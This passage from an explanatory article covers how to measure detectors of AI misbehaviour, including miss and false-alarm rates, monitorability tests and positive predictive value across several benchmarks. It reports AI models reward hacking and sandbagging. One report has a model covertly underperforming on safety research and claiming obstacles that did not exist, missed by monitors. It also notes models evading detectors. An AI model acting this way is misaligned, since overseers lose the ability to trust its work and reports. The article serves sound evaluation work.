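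Even when the requests are matched, the answers still differ in irrelevant ways. In the sycophancy class, the bad answer is always wrong and the good answer is always right. A detector that can solve the problem could therefore separate them without using the cue, while one that is weak at mathematics might miss a case because it can't identify the wrong answer. Sensitivity for this class thus partly measures the ability to solve the problems. Adding ordinary mistakes as benign cases would help separate this ability from the ability to detect sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues excluded questions that the model got wrong without the cue.

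Many of the benign answers respond to a harmful request or a planted temptation, so a detector may raise more false alarms on them than on everyday work. Half of all answers are misbehaviour by design, a much higher share than most users would expect in practice.

### Misses and false alarms in the three classes

Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as detectors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. They mainly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results are mostly for cheap detectors, many of them from 2024 and 2025. Overall miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest miss rates, and two Llama-3.1 models raised the most false alarms.

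The basic prompt tells the model to act as a safety auditor and give a yes-or-no verdict, without defining misbehaviour. A second prompt also asks for exact quotations as evidence. The paper plots the class results for all 22 models but gives exact figures for only four:

| Detector | Class | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with quotations | False alarms, with quotations |
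|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Safety | 49% | 29% | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sycophancy | 29% | 25% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gaming | 18% | 50% | 5% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Safety | 1% | 47% | 0% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sycophancy | 33% | 21% | 37% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gaming | 10% | 65% | 3% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Safety | 6% | 40% | 1% | 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Sycophancy | 24% | 18% | 17% | 36% |
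| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gaming | 21% | 55% | 5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safety | 14% | 52% | 4% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy | 49% | 14% | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gaming | 38% | 47% | 22% | 48% |

Safety violations were the easiest class to detect overall, but GPT-4o-mini missed them more often than any other class. The difficulty of a class depends partly on the detector, so a ranking of classes from one model may not hold for another.

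The low miss rates also look less impressive given the false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of the safety violations but flagged 47% of the benign answers paired with them, so it must have flagged both answers in at least 46% of the pairs. Some of these alarms may be reasonable, since the prompt doesn't define misbehaviour and some HH-RLHF answers labelled benign may be harmful. Even so, a reviewer could not use a detector that flagged nearly half of all benign work.

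Accuracy is more useful on this truth set than on most, because exactly half the answers are bad and guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on safety violations fell from 76% to about 66% with the prompt that asked for quotations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash became less accurate in every class. Qwen3-14B improved in every class, with fewer misses and similar or fewer false alarms. That prompt also asked for categories and told the detector to be conservative, so we can't attribute these changes to the quotations alone.

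Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt also had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate on safety violations fell from 49% to 19%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 29% to 54%. DeepSeek-V3's overall miss rate rose from 17% to 22%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 41% to 35%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly shifts the operating point. Most of these figures fit that conclusion, but the results for Qwen3-14B with quotations do not.

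(The paper's overall rates don't match either kind of average. DeepSeek-V3's three class miss rates give 14% when pooled and 15% as an unweighted mean, not 17%. The class figures are more informative anyway.)

Across all 22 models, the miss rate and the false alarm rate had a correlation of −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.78. Detectors with no skill can also produce a negative correlation. A detector that flags a random 30% of answers has a miss rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and one that flags a random 60% has rates of 40% and 60%. A group of such detectors would have a correlation of −1.

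GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both rates, and many models were worse than some other model on both, so the correlation does not mean that every improvement in one rate must worsen the other. Each model answered only yes or no, so there are no thresholds to adjust and no ROC curves to compare.

### Training on one class and testing on another

Sycophantic answers and insecure code are easy to produce in bulk, but examples of specification gaming are harder to collect. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector trained on the easily produced classes would also catch specification gaming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different parts of their training data and on all of it. None of the data shows specification gaming, so every detector had to recognise it without training examples.

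Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate, both in percent.

| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophancy, questions | Sycophancy, reasoning | Gaming, code | Gaming, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 29 | 17 / 51 | 54 / 5 | 62 / 6 | 49 / 35 | 33 / 11 |
| Insecure code | 0 / 3 | 27 / 39 | 57 / 2 | 69 / 0 | 86 / 6 | 47 / 0 |
| Sycophancy, questions | 21 / 67 | 2 / 93 | 5 / 66 | 2 / 85 | 7 / 89 | 1 / 64 |
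| All samples | 0 / 2 | 12 / 17 | 17 / 16 | 17 / 25 | 70 / 7 | 35 / 2 |

In the first row, the untrained model missed 59% of the insecure code and 17% of the harmful answers. Both belong to the safety class, so a single score for that class would not show this difference.

After training on insecure code, the detector detected insecure code almost perfectly but missed 86% of gaming in code, up from 49% before training. Training on all the samples instead gave a miss rate of 70% for gaming. Neither the average score nor the insecure-code score shows that the trained detector catches fewer gaming cases than the original.

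Yang and colleagues describe this as negative transfer, but the false alarm rates suggest a milder interpretation. Training on all the samples also cut false alarms on gaming in code from 35% to 7%. Accuracy rose from 58% to about 62%, which could be chance with 149 pairs. The detector flagged code much less often, but its ability to tell gaming from honest work stayed about the same and was never much better than guessing. Training on insecure code alone gave 54% accuracy. If the detectors had produced numerical scores, the team could have compared them at the same false alarm rate.

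The detector trained on sycophantic answers to questions missed almost no misbehaviour in most classes, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of benign answers.

The team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Training on all samples again lowered the miss rate on insecure code, from 15% to 0.4%, and raised it on gaming in code, from 43% to 78%. Some other results did not repeat. After training on sycophantic reasoning problems without reasoning traces, the smaller model missed 4% of such cases and the larger one missed 64%. The team used a single random seed for the training runs, so individual figures may be unreliable. The failure on gaming deserves more weight because it appeared in both models. Lie detectors can have similar trouble when the type of lie changes.

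### Reward hacking split into 54 types

A single class can also be split more finely. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides reward hacking in code into 54 types within ten categories. Its benchmark, TRACE, from the company Patronus AI, has 517 synthetic transcripts, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

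The types range from deleting a failing test to adding excessive comments so that a program looks well documented. About 39% of the examples have more than one type, but 268 hacked transcripts are still too few to measure sensitivity for each of the 54 types. Each type has roughly five to ten examples on average, and a detector that caught five out of five could still have a true sensitivity of only 55%.

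Deshpande and colleagues report a "Detection Rate" of 45% for GPT-5.2 when it sees one transcript at a time, and 63% when it compares transcripts in groups. They describe the higher figure as the share of hacks that the model detects, but they define the Detection Rate as macro F1. Macro F1 is usually the average of two F1 scores, one with hacks as the positives and one with benign transcripts as the positives.

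On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a detector could get a macro F1 of 45% by catching about an eighth of the hacks with no false alarms, or by catching every hack but also flagging 89% of the benign transcripts. Flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 50%. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision and very poor recall, but it doesn't give both error rates for every model, so readers can't recover the sensitivities.

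TRACE reports a Match Rate for each category, which is the share of correctly flagged hacks where the detector also described the right type. It is therefore not a measure of sensitivity. Scores were roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical hacks such as changing tests, and 0 to 0.4 for categories such as style manipulation, information leakage and misuse of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the matches. It was shown the correct labels and told to be generous, which may have raised the scores.

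Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what counts as a hack. The taxonomy includes unused imports and needlessly slow algorithms, but the detectors often treated poor solutions as bad engineering rather than as hacks. The engineers who reviewed the dataset also rejected more examples in subjective categories such as complexity gaming. A clearer mistake was that detectors often cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, even though the user had failed to notice the problem.

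### garak's scores and the class mix

garak's detectors check whether a model's response shows a particular failure, such as complying with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules). Some look for fixed strings and others use models. For each detector it has evaluated, garak publishes precision, recall and F1, calculated from responses with a mixture of human and model labels. When a detector has at least 50 labelled responses, the published metrics can also include a confidence interval for F1.

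Scoring detectors one by one avoids pooling, but F1 still depends on how many of the labelled responses are true instances. Call that share π, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Then

F1 = 2πs / (πs + (1 − π)f + π).

The earlier invented detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its rating on garak's scale would depend entirely on the mix:

| Share of true instances | F1 | garak's rating |
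|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | excellent |
| 10% | 0.71 | good |
| 1% | 0.24 | poor |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | critical |

A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, which garak would rate "good". If two detectors are tested on sets with different proportions of positive and negative cases, ranking them by F1 partly reflects the difference between the sets. A sample metrics file in the documentation has dataset balancing turned off. The confidence intervals don't account for this difference, because resampling keeps the original proportions. Readers need the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the numbers of positive and negative cases.

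Detector errors can also distort the results of a scan. When garak has a detector's sensitivity and specificity, it uses them to calculate the confidence interval for the attack success rate. Otherwise, it calculates the interval as if the detector made no errors.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption can be badly wrong. The team ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and compared the default detectors with Grok-4.1 prompted as a detector. In 22 categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses. For those categories, the team used GPT-5.2's classifications as the reference labels.

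The default detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses overall. Agreement was 100% for "AV Spam Scanning", 21% for "MalwareGen" and 2% for "Misleading". The overall figure leaves out the three categories where the detectors mostly agreed, so it may understate how well the default detectors do across all 25 categories. These figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

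An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and reversing every verdict would give 98%. The most likely explanation is that the default detector and GPT-5.2 used different definitions of a successful attack. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against 200 human labels and found 93% agreement, but the first author alone assigned those labels, using the same success criteria as the prompted detector. This agreement is some evidence that GPT-5.2 applied those criteria correctly, but it doesn't show which definition is right for each category.

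Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of responses, but the default detectors were better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. Replacing 17 of the default detectors with Grok-4.1 raised overall accuracy to 89.9%, compared with 89.3% from replacing them all.

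## How scores change with what the detector is shown

Even for a single class on a single truth set, a detector's sensitivity depends on whether it sees the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, on how long the agent reasoned, and on which models produced and judged the run. In MALT, for example, hiding the reasoning trace made sandbagging harder to detect but had little effect on the detection of reward hacking.

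In an early comparison in March 2025, Baker and colleagues tested detectors on coding agents. Detectors that read the reasoning trace found reward hacking more effectively than those that saw only actions and outputs, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). How much the trace helps depends on the behaviour class. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough without the trace, whereas sandbagging is hard to confirm from actions alone.

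### Labels that don't depend on reading intent

A detector that reads the reasoning trace has an unfair advantage if annotators labelled the runs by reading the same trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) instead takes its labels from the model's behaviour. It uses three kinds of test to measure monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably detectors can find mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

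An intervention test runs the same task with and without a controlled change, such as a hint that points to one answer. If the model gives the hinted answer much more often when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced its answers, whatever the reasoning trace contains. The detector has to determine from a run whether the hint influenced the answer.

A process test uses a problem with few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. A correct answer is evidence that the model took one of those routes, and the detector has to identify the steps. These tests have no natural negatives, because a wrong answer doesn't reveal which steps the model skipped. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies six of the tests to 12 models, reports only sensitivity for process tests, so a detector that always answered yes could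 get full marks.

An outcome-property test relies on a property the tester can measure in the output. For instance, some coding tasks have no honest solution, so a passing answer is strong evidence of reward hacking. The detector has to predict the property from whatever part of the run it is shown.

Labels of this sort still contain errors. OpenAI read runs by hand from Confirmation Consent, which tests whether an agent gets permission before acting, and found that most of the detector's misses were disagreements with the grader that had assigned the labels. In some runs, the detector and grader disagreed about which file operation needed permission. In others, the user had approved the action in a later message, which a detector limited to the reasoning trace couldn't see.

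### The combined metric

Guan and colleagues summarise a detector's performance with g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the simple form:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

The invented reward hacking detector from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. Unlike F1, g-mean² doesn't depend on the share of true instances in the truth set.

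The squared geometric mean hides which kind of error a detector makes. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.76, the same as the invented detector, but raises four times as many false alarms. Readers also need to check whether a paper has squared the mean, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses the unsquared version for outcome-property tests, which would give the invented detector 0.87.

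Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 60, a share of R = (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds. If the detector reports the hint's influence in 30 of the 60 runs, its observed sensitivity is 50%. Guan and colleagues divide this by R, which gives 75%. Their full formula, as Fu and colleagues present it, is

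g-mean² = min(1, s/R) × √(c₁ × c₀).

Here s is the observed sensitivity, c₁ is the specificity on runs that had the hint but didn't give the hinted answer, and c₀ is the specificity on runs without the hint. If both specificities are 90%, the score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

Fu and colleagues prove that the adjusted sensitivity is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the detector catches. The true share is 75% only if all 30 flags fell on the 40 runs where the hint changed the answer. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on the 20 runs that would have ended the same way without the hint, in which case the detector caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. More runs wouldn't show the true share, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint.

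The choice between the upper and lower bounds can reverse a conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to produce more informative reasoning, its score on one set of logic problems rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points using the lower one. The two bounds are equal if the model never gives the target answer without the intervention, so the best tests use hints towards answers that the model would otherwise almost never choose. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in a research note in October 2026.

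When an intervention is weak, a detector can reach the maximum adjusted sensitivity by flagging very few runs. For example, if a hint raises the rate of the target answer only from 28 to 30 in 100, R is about 0.07, and flagging 2 of the 30 runs is enough. OpenAI filters out problems where noise dominates and doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the instances show a detectable effect.

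MonitorBench, a later benchmark, scores intervention tests by adjusted sensitivity alone, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). Because the formula omits specificity, a detector that always reports an influence scores a perfect 1. "Monitorability" scores in two papers can therefore measure different things.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The detector saw the inputs plus the reasoning trace, the actions and outputs, or both. Detectors that saw the trace did substantially better than those limited to actions, and scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. Guan and colleagues had found the same in 2025.

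Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the detector saw only the trace or saw everything. Astra scored higher when the detector saw only the actions.

Most of the decline in the trace-only condition comes from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty. With both models at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test, and this is the relevant comparison for someone who uses the model at that setting. When traces of equal length are compared, the results vary by test. This second comparison better shows whether Astra's reasoning is less informative for its length.

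| Test | Detector sees only the reasoning trace | Detector sees only actions and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Tasks (reward hacking) | Astra lower with short traces, slightly higher with long ones | Astra higher, because the detector raised more false alarms on Sol |
| ShadeArena (a secret side task) | small gap with short traces, mostly gone with long ones | Astra higher at high reasoning effort, because its misconduct was more conspicuous |
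| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | gap mostly gone with long traces | not among the largest differences |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Astra lower, even with long traces | Astra higher, because its answers acknowledged the intervention more often |
| Destructive Actions | Astra lower, even with long traces | not among the largest differences |
| Confirmation Consent | Astra slightly higher with long traces, but most misses were label disagreements | Astra higher at medium reasoning effort, because of two misses on Sol |

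On Patient Opinion, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning traces contained rationales that looked independent of the intervention. Its final answers, however, cited the intervention more often than Sol's did. A single monitorability score for Astra would average the two results and hide the difference between its reasoning traces and its final answers.

On Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra's advantages came from false alarms on Sol. The detector flagged some runs that the grader had labelled benign but in which Sol had tried a hack and then undone it. Under METR's rule, which counts attempts, some of these false alarms could have counted as true positives. With short traces, Astra did worse, partly because of where the detector set the boundary between hacks and benign behaviour and partly because of Astra's wording. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code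 modularisation, whereas Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint.

### The models on both sides of the test

When each model produces its own runs, the truth set changes with the model, because Astra's reward hacks and benign runs differ from Sol's. A change in sensitivity may mean that the new model's misconduct is harder or easier to spot, or that the model misbehaves in different ways. Giving both models the same tasks helps, but they can still behave differently on them.

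Scores also depend on the detector and its prompt, as the AutoMonitor-Bench results showed. Fu and colleagues tested their trained models with several detectors, and the size of the improvement varied from detector to detector. In the Astra tests, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the detector for both Astra's runs and Sol's own. If a language model's own style of reasoning is easier for it to interpret, this could explain part of the gap. Repeating the test with an unrelated detector would help settle this.

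Newer models may also need less written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without a reasoning trace, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that would take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. But if models write down less of their reasoning, a detector that sees everything will have less of an advantage over one that sees only actions.

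Outside testers may not see the raw reasoning trace. UK AISI received summaries of Astra's reasoning through the same interface as ordinary users, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. A score measured on raw traces doesn't apply to a detector that receives incomplete summaries, so describing the test condition as "with reasoning" is too vague.

In all of these tests, the detector judges a fixed record. Letting it ask the model follow-up questions would be a separate test condition, because the replies would give it new evidence. The tester would have to ask the same questions after benign runs to measure how many false alarms the replies cause.

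### Later evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitorability has fallen since Sol, but reports that Astra is less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings can both be true, because the first is about how easily misbehaviour can be detected and the second is about how often it happens. Models may also evade detectors deliberately. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

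Even a detector that sees both reasoning and actions can miss a pattern that people notice when they compare many runs. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks, or reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to a post by OpenAI's alignment team, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in most of these sessions the reasoning trace contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's detectors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

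The researchers then tested the effect of framing by giving Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list with the safety framing and about 16% with the capabilities framing.

This is evidence that the framing affected performance, and it doesn't depend on judging the model's intent. But it doesn't establish sandbagging, which has to be deliberate. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, suggests a simpler explanation, that the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. The comparison also can't identify which runs went poorly because of the framing. Without those labels, nobody can calculate an exact sensitivity for the detectors that missed these runs.

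### Reading a table of classes by conditions

All this is clearest in a table with a row for each class and a column for each condition. In the invented example below, one detector reads the same runs three times, with its threshold set each time to give a 5% false positive rate.

| Class | True instances | Actions only | Reasoning trace only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 80 | 64 (80%) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
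| Sandbagging | 20 | 4 (20%) | 14 (70%) | 15 (75%) |
| Lying about results | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

Comparisons along a row are the most reliable because they use the same runs. The detector caught ten more of the 20 sandbagging runs when shown the trace than when shown the actions. The difference can't be due to the tasks or the models that produced the runs, which were the same, or to a looser threshold, because the false positive rates are equal. The difference between 14 and 15 is only one run, so it means little.

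Comparisons down a column are weaker because, as in MALT, the classes may differ in how testers obtained the runs as well as in the behaviour itself.

The 100% for lying is the least reliable result in the table because it is based on only three cases. A detector with a true sensitivity of 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time. OpenAI withholds results for outcome-property tests with fewer than three positives, so this row would just meet that minimum, but three positives are far too few to compare detectors.

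Comparing scores on different parts of the same runs keeps every positive in each condition, but most other comparisons split the positives into smaller groups. Splitting the 20 sandbagging runs evenly across two models and five levels of reasoning effort would leave two in each group. Requiring a reasoning trace cuts even MALT's 98 reward hacking runs to 45.

Small differences take far more data to detect. A tester needs about 200 positives in each of two cells to have an 80% chance of telling a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90%, if the cells contain different runs. If both cells contain the same runs, fewer positives are enough, provided that the detector's verdicts mostly agree between the cells.

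Empty cells can also distort an average. If there are too few sandbagging runs with short traces, the average for short traces covers only the other classes, and the detector may appear to improve because its hardest class is missing. A tester can fill the gaps quickly by prompting a model to misbehave, but that adds another condition to the comparison. Natural cases take longer to collect, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

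## Positive predictive value and how common the behaviour is

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged run contains real misbehaviour. It depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all runs in which the behaviour occurs.

### The formula

Suppose a detector with sensitivity s and false positive rate f searches N runs, and a share p of them contain the behaviour. The detector flags sNp of the Np true instances and fN(1 − p) of the benign runs. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

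PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

METR's best reward hacking detector had s = 0.87 and f = 0.05 on MALT. With those rates, 10,000 runs would give these counts:

| Base rate | True instances | Caught | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,350 | 650 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 450 | 66% |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 13 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 9 | about 1 | about 500 | 1.7% |

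The detector is equally accurate in every row. Between the first row and the last, false alarms only double, but the number of true instances it catches falls from 4,350 to about 9.

The formula is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a run contains the behaviour by the likelihood ratio, s/f, which is 17.4 here. At a 1% base rate, odds of 1:99 become 17.4:99, a probability of 15%. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* uses the same ratio to predict the PPV in a medical database from a validation study with a different disease prevalence.

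When a behaviour is rare, reducing false positives raises the PPV far more than catching the last few cases does. At a 1% base rate, raising the sensitivity of METR's detector from 87% to 100% would lift the PPV only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false positive rate instead would lift it to 26%.

A PPV of 15% can still be useful. At a 1% base rate, a reviewer who reads the 582 flagged runs finds 87 of the 100 reward hacks, whereas 582 runs picked at random would contain about six.

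### Why the PPV from a balanced truth set doesn't carry over

On a truth set with equal numbers of reward hacks and benign runs, METR's detector would have a PPV of 95%. But the tester chose that 50% base rate when building the set. Medical researchers face the same problem when they recruit one healthy person for every patient. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against reading the PPV directly from such a study, and recommends calculating it from the sensitivity, specificity and true prevalence.

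Correcting PPV for the base rate can change it drastically. Half the answers in the safety violations dataset that Yang and colleagues collected are misbehaviour. On that dataset, DeepSeek-V3 had a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 47%, which gives a PPV of 68%. At a base rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a PPV of 2%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or anomalous agent behaviour. In the test sets that also included normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then tested their own detectors on synthetic runs, in some of which an agent obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879,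 but at a 2% attack rate its PPV would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* raises the same problem with using AUROC (also called the C-statistic) to evaluate the scores hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. Even a score with 99% sensitivity and 96% specificity has a PPV of only 34% if 2% of patients have the condition.

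Some benchmarks now report PPV at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, uses 8%. It counts a detector as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a PPV of at least 70%. A detector with 75% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 2.8% or less to qualify. At a base rate of 1%, a detector with 75% sensitivity and a 2.8% false positive rate would have a PPV of only about 21%. The 8% is the rate of malicious requests by users, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

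A user can also start from the PPV they need and work out the highest tolerable false positive rate:

f = [sp / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

With a sensitivity (s) of 0.87, a PPV of 50% requires a false positive rate (f) below about 0.9% at a 1% base rate, and below about 0.09% at a 0.1% base rate. In practice f must be even lower, because a stricter threshold also reduces sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the limit at a 1% base rate would drop to 0.6%. METR sees significant room for improvement where users can accept only very few false positives.

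### The false positive rate can change too

So far, this section has assumed that only the base rate differs between the truth set and real use. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, but notes that they can vary with the study design and the population. This caveat matters a great deal for detectors of AI misbehaviour.

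The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be 11.7% if all the benign runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers describe the mix of benign runs used to calculate each PPV.

The team also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it caught 88% of hijacked runs on one benchmark and 87% on another. But it flagged 3.8% of benign runs on the first and 31.3% on the second, so its PPV at a 2% attack rate would be 32% on the first and 5% on the second, a difference that sensitivity alone doesn't show.

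Users can roughly check the false positive rate on their own runs, without labels. If a detector flags 6% of those runs and the behaviour is rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 6%. The flag rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because a low rate could also mean the detector misses every instance of the behaviour.

### A separate PPV for each class

Each class of misbehaviour has its own base rate, so it needs its own PPV. At a 5% false positive rate, METR's best sensitivities were 0.87 for reward hacking and 0.78 for sandbagging. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of runs contain reward hacking and 0.1% contain sandbagging. In 10,000 runs:

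| Class | True instances | Caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 500 | 435 | 475 | 48% |
| Sandbagging | 10 | about 8 | about 500 | 1.5% |

Sensitivity is fairly close for reward hacking and sandbagging, but about half the reward hacking flags are real, compared with almost none of the sandbagging flags. Pooling the two classes gives a PPV of 31%, which would mislead a reviewer about both.

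Base rates also differ between groups of users. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model flagged agents for seriously weakening or evading review in 1.9% of public coding sessions. One user accounted for almost half of these cases.

A detector for one class may also flag a different kind of misbehaviour, and the tester has to decide whether that is a false positive. METR's main results leave such runs out, which real use doesn't allow. Let r be the share of runs with another kind of misbehaviour, and g the share of those that the detector flags. If these flags count as false, the formula becomes

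PPV = sp / (sp + gr + f(1 − p − r)).

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs contain reward hacking and another 2% contain sandbagging. A reward hacking detector catches 87 of the 100 reward hacks. It also flags 80 of the 200 sandbagging runs and, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 49 of the remaining 9,700 runs.

| Treatment of the 80 sandbagging runs | PPV |
|---|---|
| Count them as false positives | 40% |
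| Leave them out | 64% |
| Count them as true positives | 77% |

When the aim is to estimate how often agents hack their rewards, the 80 runs count as errors and the PPV is 40%. A reviewer looking for any misconduct can use the 77% figure, but the detector is then being scored as a general misbehaviour detector, so the tester should also measure its sensitivity to all misbehaviour. Leaving the 80 runs out gives a PPV that no reviewer would see in practice. The simplest solution is to publish the three counts (87, 80 and 49) separately so that readers can calculate the PPV they need.

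### Uncertainty in the PPV

The sampling error in METR's sensitivity for reward hacking, which could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, has little effect on the PPV for rare behaviour. The other inputs matter more:

| Input varied, with the others at s = 0.87, f = 5% and p = 1% | Range of the input | Range of the PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% to 92% | 14% to 16% |
| False positive rate | 3.8% to 6.6% | 12% to 19% |
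| Base rate | 0.5% to 2% | 8% to 26% |

The range for the false positive rate is the sampling error from 51 false alarms in 1,014 benign runs. The range for the base rate is invented, but for most behaviour classes an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

#### When a detector raises no false alarms

At a stricter threshold, a detector might flag none of the 1,014 benign runs. The PPV on the truth set would then be 100%, but the true false positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

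Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 patients. For 1,014 benign runs, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.3%. If the detector's sensitivity were still 0.87, its PPV at a 0.1% base rate could be as low as about 23%. To be confident of a PPV of at least 50% at that base rate, a tester would need about 3,450 benign runs with no false alarms.

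One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, giving it an apparent PPV of 100%. They rightly also reported that its true PPV might be as low as 77% at a 2% attack rate.

The upper limit is cautious, and the most likely value of f is lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, compares the rule of three with Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior, an assumption about f made beforehand. It warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. For 1,014 runs without a false alarm, a uniform prior gives an average f of about 0.10%, while the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives 0.05%. At a 0.1% base rate, these averages imply PPVs of 47% and 64%. Testing more benign runs is the best way to reduce this dependence on the prior.

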